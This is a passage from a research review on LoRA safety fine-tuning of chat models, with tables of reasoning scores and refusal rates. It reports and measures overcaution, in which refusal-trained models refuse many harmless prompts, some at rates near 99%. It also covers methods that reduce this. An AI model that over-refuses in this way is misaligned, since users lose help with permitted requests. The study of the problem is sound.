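| | Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Mou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
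| Chat models | Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B |
| Safety data | DirectRefusal, with one fixed thought before each refusal | Jailbreak prompts with a separate answer to each |
| LoRA rank | 1 | 8, or 16 for the largest model |
| Learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Ability tests | Choosing causes and effects, reading comprehension, judging what a text implies | Knowledge, mathematics, code and conversation |

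The entries for DirectRefusal and rank 1 are Xue and Mirzasoleiman's default settings. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. A model with 1.5 billion weights may have less capacity for a separate refusal rule, and training at a higher learning rate with a single repeated thought is harsher. Neither team measured the dimension of instruction following or of reasoning. The evidence that LoRA can preserve a chat model's benchmark scores is stronger, because it comes from four larger models and a wider range of tests, but it doesn't show that LoRA works at every size and setting.

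### The same update size with different refusals

Xie and colleagues compared original and rewritten refusals from DirectRefusal using QLoRA. They trained s1.1-7B at rank 16 for 15 passes.

| Version | Reasoning average | Safe responses | Harmful-response rate, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| QLoRA, original refusals | 58.0 | 38.3 | 56.8 |
| QLoRA, rewritten refusals | 59.2 | 98.7 | 4.7 |
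| Full-parameter, rewritten refusals | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 |

The model kept its reasoning ability when trained on the original refusals only because it learned nothing useful from them. When trained on refusals rewritten in its own words, it became very safe with no measurable loss of reasoning. Full-parameter training on the same rewritten set had lowered reasoning by nine points, so both the wording and the training method mattered.

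Familiar wording could help because a weak update can turn a fairly likely refusal into the model's most likely response, while a very unlikely fixed sentence would need a much larger increase in probability. The learning rate was $1 \times 10^{-5}$, a fifth of the rate Xue and Mirzasoleiman used to make other reasoning models safe with the original DirectRefusal.

The experiment with the original refusals needs repeating, however. The model's scores on five tests, including the 12,032-question MMLU-Pro, were the same to the first decimal before and after training. Such close agreement would be surprising if the weights had changed much. Either the training barely affected the model or the tests ran without the learned weight updates.

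### Over-refusal with LoRA

None of these three studies reports over-refusal for its LoRA models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test for it. Mou and colleagues give no rate of over-refusal for any model, even though WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts. Xie and colleagues ran XSTest only on fully fine-tuned models. Mathematics problems and exam questions look nothing like harmful requests, so a model can keep its scores on them and still refuse harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process.

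When Lee and colleagues trained models on DirectRefusal with LoRA, the models lost little reasoning ability but refused many of XSTest's harmless prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues used rank-32 LoRA to train a model to refuse political manipulation, and it also over-refused severely. They used the same learning rate as Mou and colleagues did in their LoRA runs, but trained on ten times as many refusals.

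In the broadest test, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (*C-ΔΘ*, 2026) trained each of six Llama and Gemma chat models separately on five categories of refusals (crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content), using rank-32 LoRA and about 700 refusals per category. Before this training, the models refused between 0.4% and 1.4% of harmless prompts. The 30 resulting models refused between 18.6% and 99.2%, and all but one refused more than half.

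The training data probably made this worse. The harmful prompts are worded much like the harmless ones, and some are barely harmful. One health prompt asks for three words on feeling unwell today, and its harmless counterpart asks for three adjectives that describe a day. A model trained to refuse the first is likely to refuse the second too. Kasliwal and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times that of Mou and colleagues, and reported no general ability scores for these models.

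Another of their experiments separates the strength of an update from its rank. They trained one LoRA copy of Gemma 3 4B on harmful prompts paired with refusals and another on the same prompts paired with compliant openings such as "Sure! Allow me to". They subtracted the second set of weight changes from the first and added a multiple of the difference to the original model's weights. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

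| Category | Ordinary LoRA on refusals | Difference × 1 | Difference × 1.5 | Difference × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 57.0 / 99.8 | 2.2 / 83.6 | 7.8 / 96.0 | 42.0 / 99.2 |
| Hate | 18.6 / 99.6 | 1.0 / 86.4 | 1.4 / 92.4 | 4.2 / 96.8 |
| Health | 83.4 / 99.4 | 4.2 / 47.2 | 40.2 / 89.0 | 89.2 / 99.0 |
| Legal | 90.8 / 99.2 | 3.2 / 23.8 | 34.4 / 81.8 | 86.4 / 96.6 |
| Sexual | 68.6 / 99.6 | 3.6 / 83.0 | 32.2 / 99.0 | 82.0 / 100.0 |

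Doubling the weight update raised refusals of harmless health prompts from 4% to 89%, even though scaling an update doesn't change its rank. A smaller update limited over-refusal, but in the health and legal categories the model still answered most harmful prompts. For crime and hate, at the right update strength, the model refused over 90% of harmful prompts and fewer than 8% of harmless ones, although the training data contained no harmless prompts.

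The choice of weights also matters. Kasliwal and colleagues' main method changes fewer than 5% of a model's weights, chosen by estimating which ones contribute most to refusal. For crime on Llama 3.1 8B, applying the subtraction to the output weights of all the MLP layers made the model refuse 15.4% of harmless prompts and 86.0% of harmful ones. Applying it only to the chosen weights gave 2.6% and 83.6%, and the model's MMLU score did not fall. For sexual content on the same model, however, the restricted version refused more harmless prompts (7.2% against 3.8%) and about as many harmful ones. The method also relies on harmless prompts, because the team set the strength of each update using a limit on how many of them the model could refuse.

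Harmless training data still helps when LoRA limits the update. Menezes and colleagues used LoRA for all six models in their scan, and a larger share of general data still reduced over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues used harmless examples to restrict the update itself. They penalised the KL divergence between the model's predictions on those examples and the original model's, instead of training the model to reproduce the answers. Adding about 5,000 factual political questions in this way reduced refusals of similar questions from 32.94% to 4.16%, the drop mentioned earlier.
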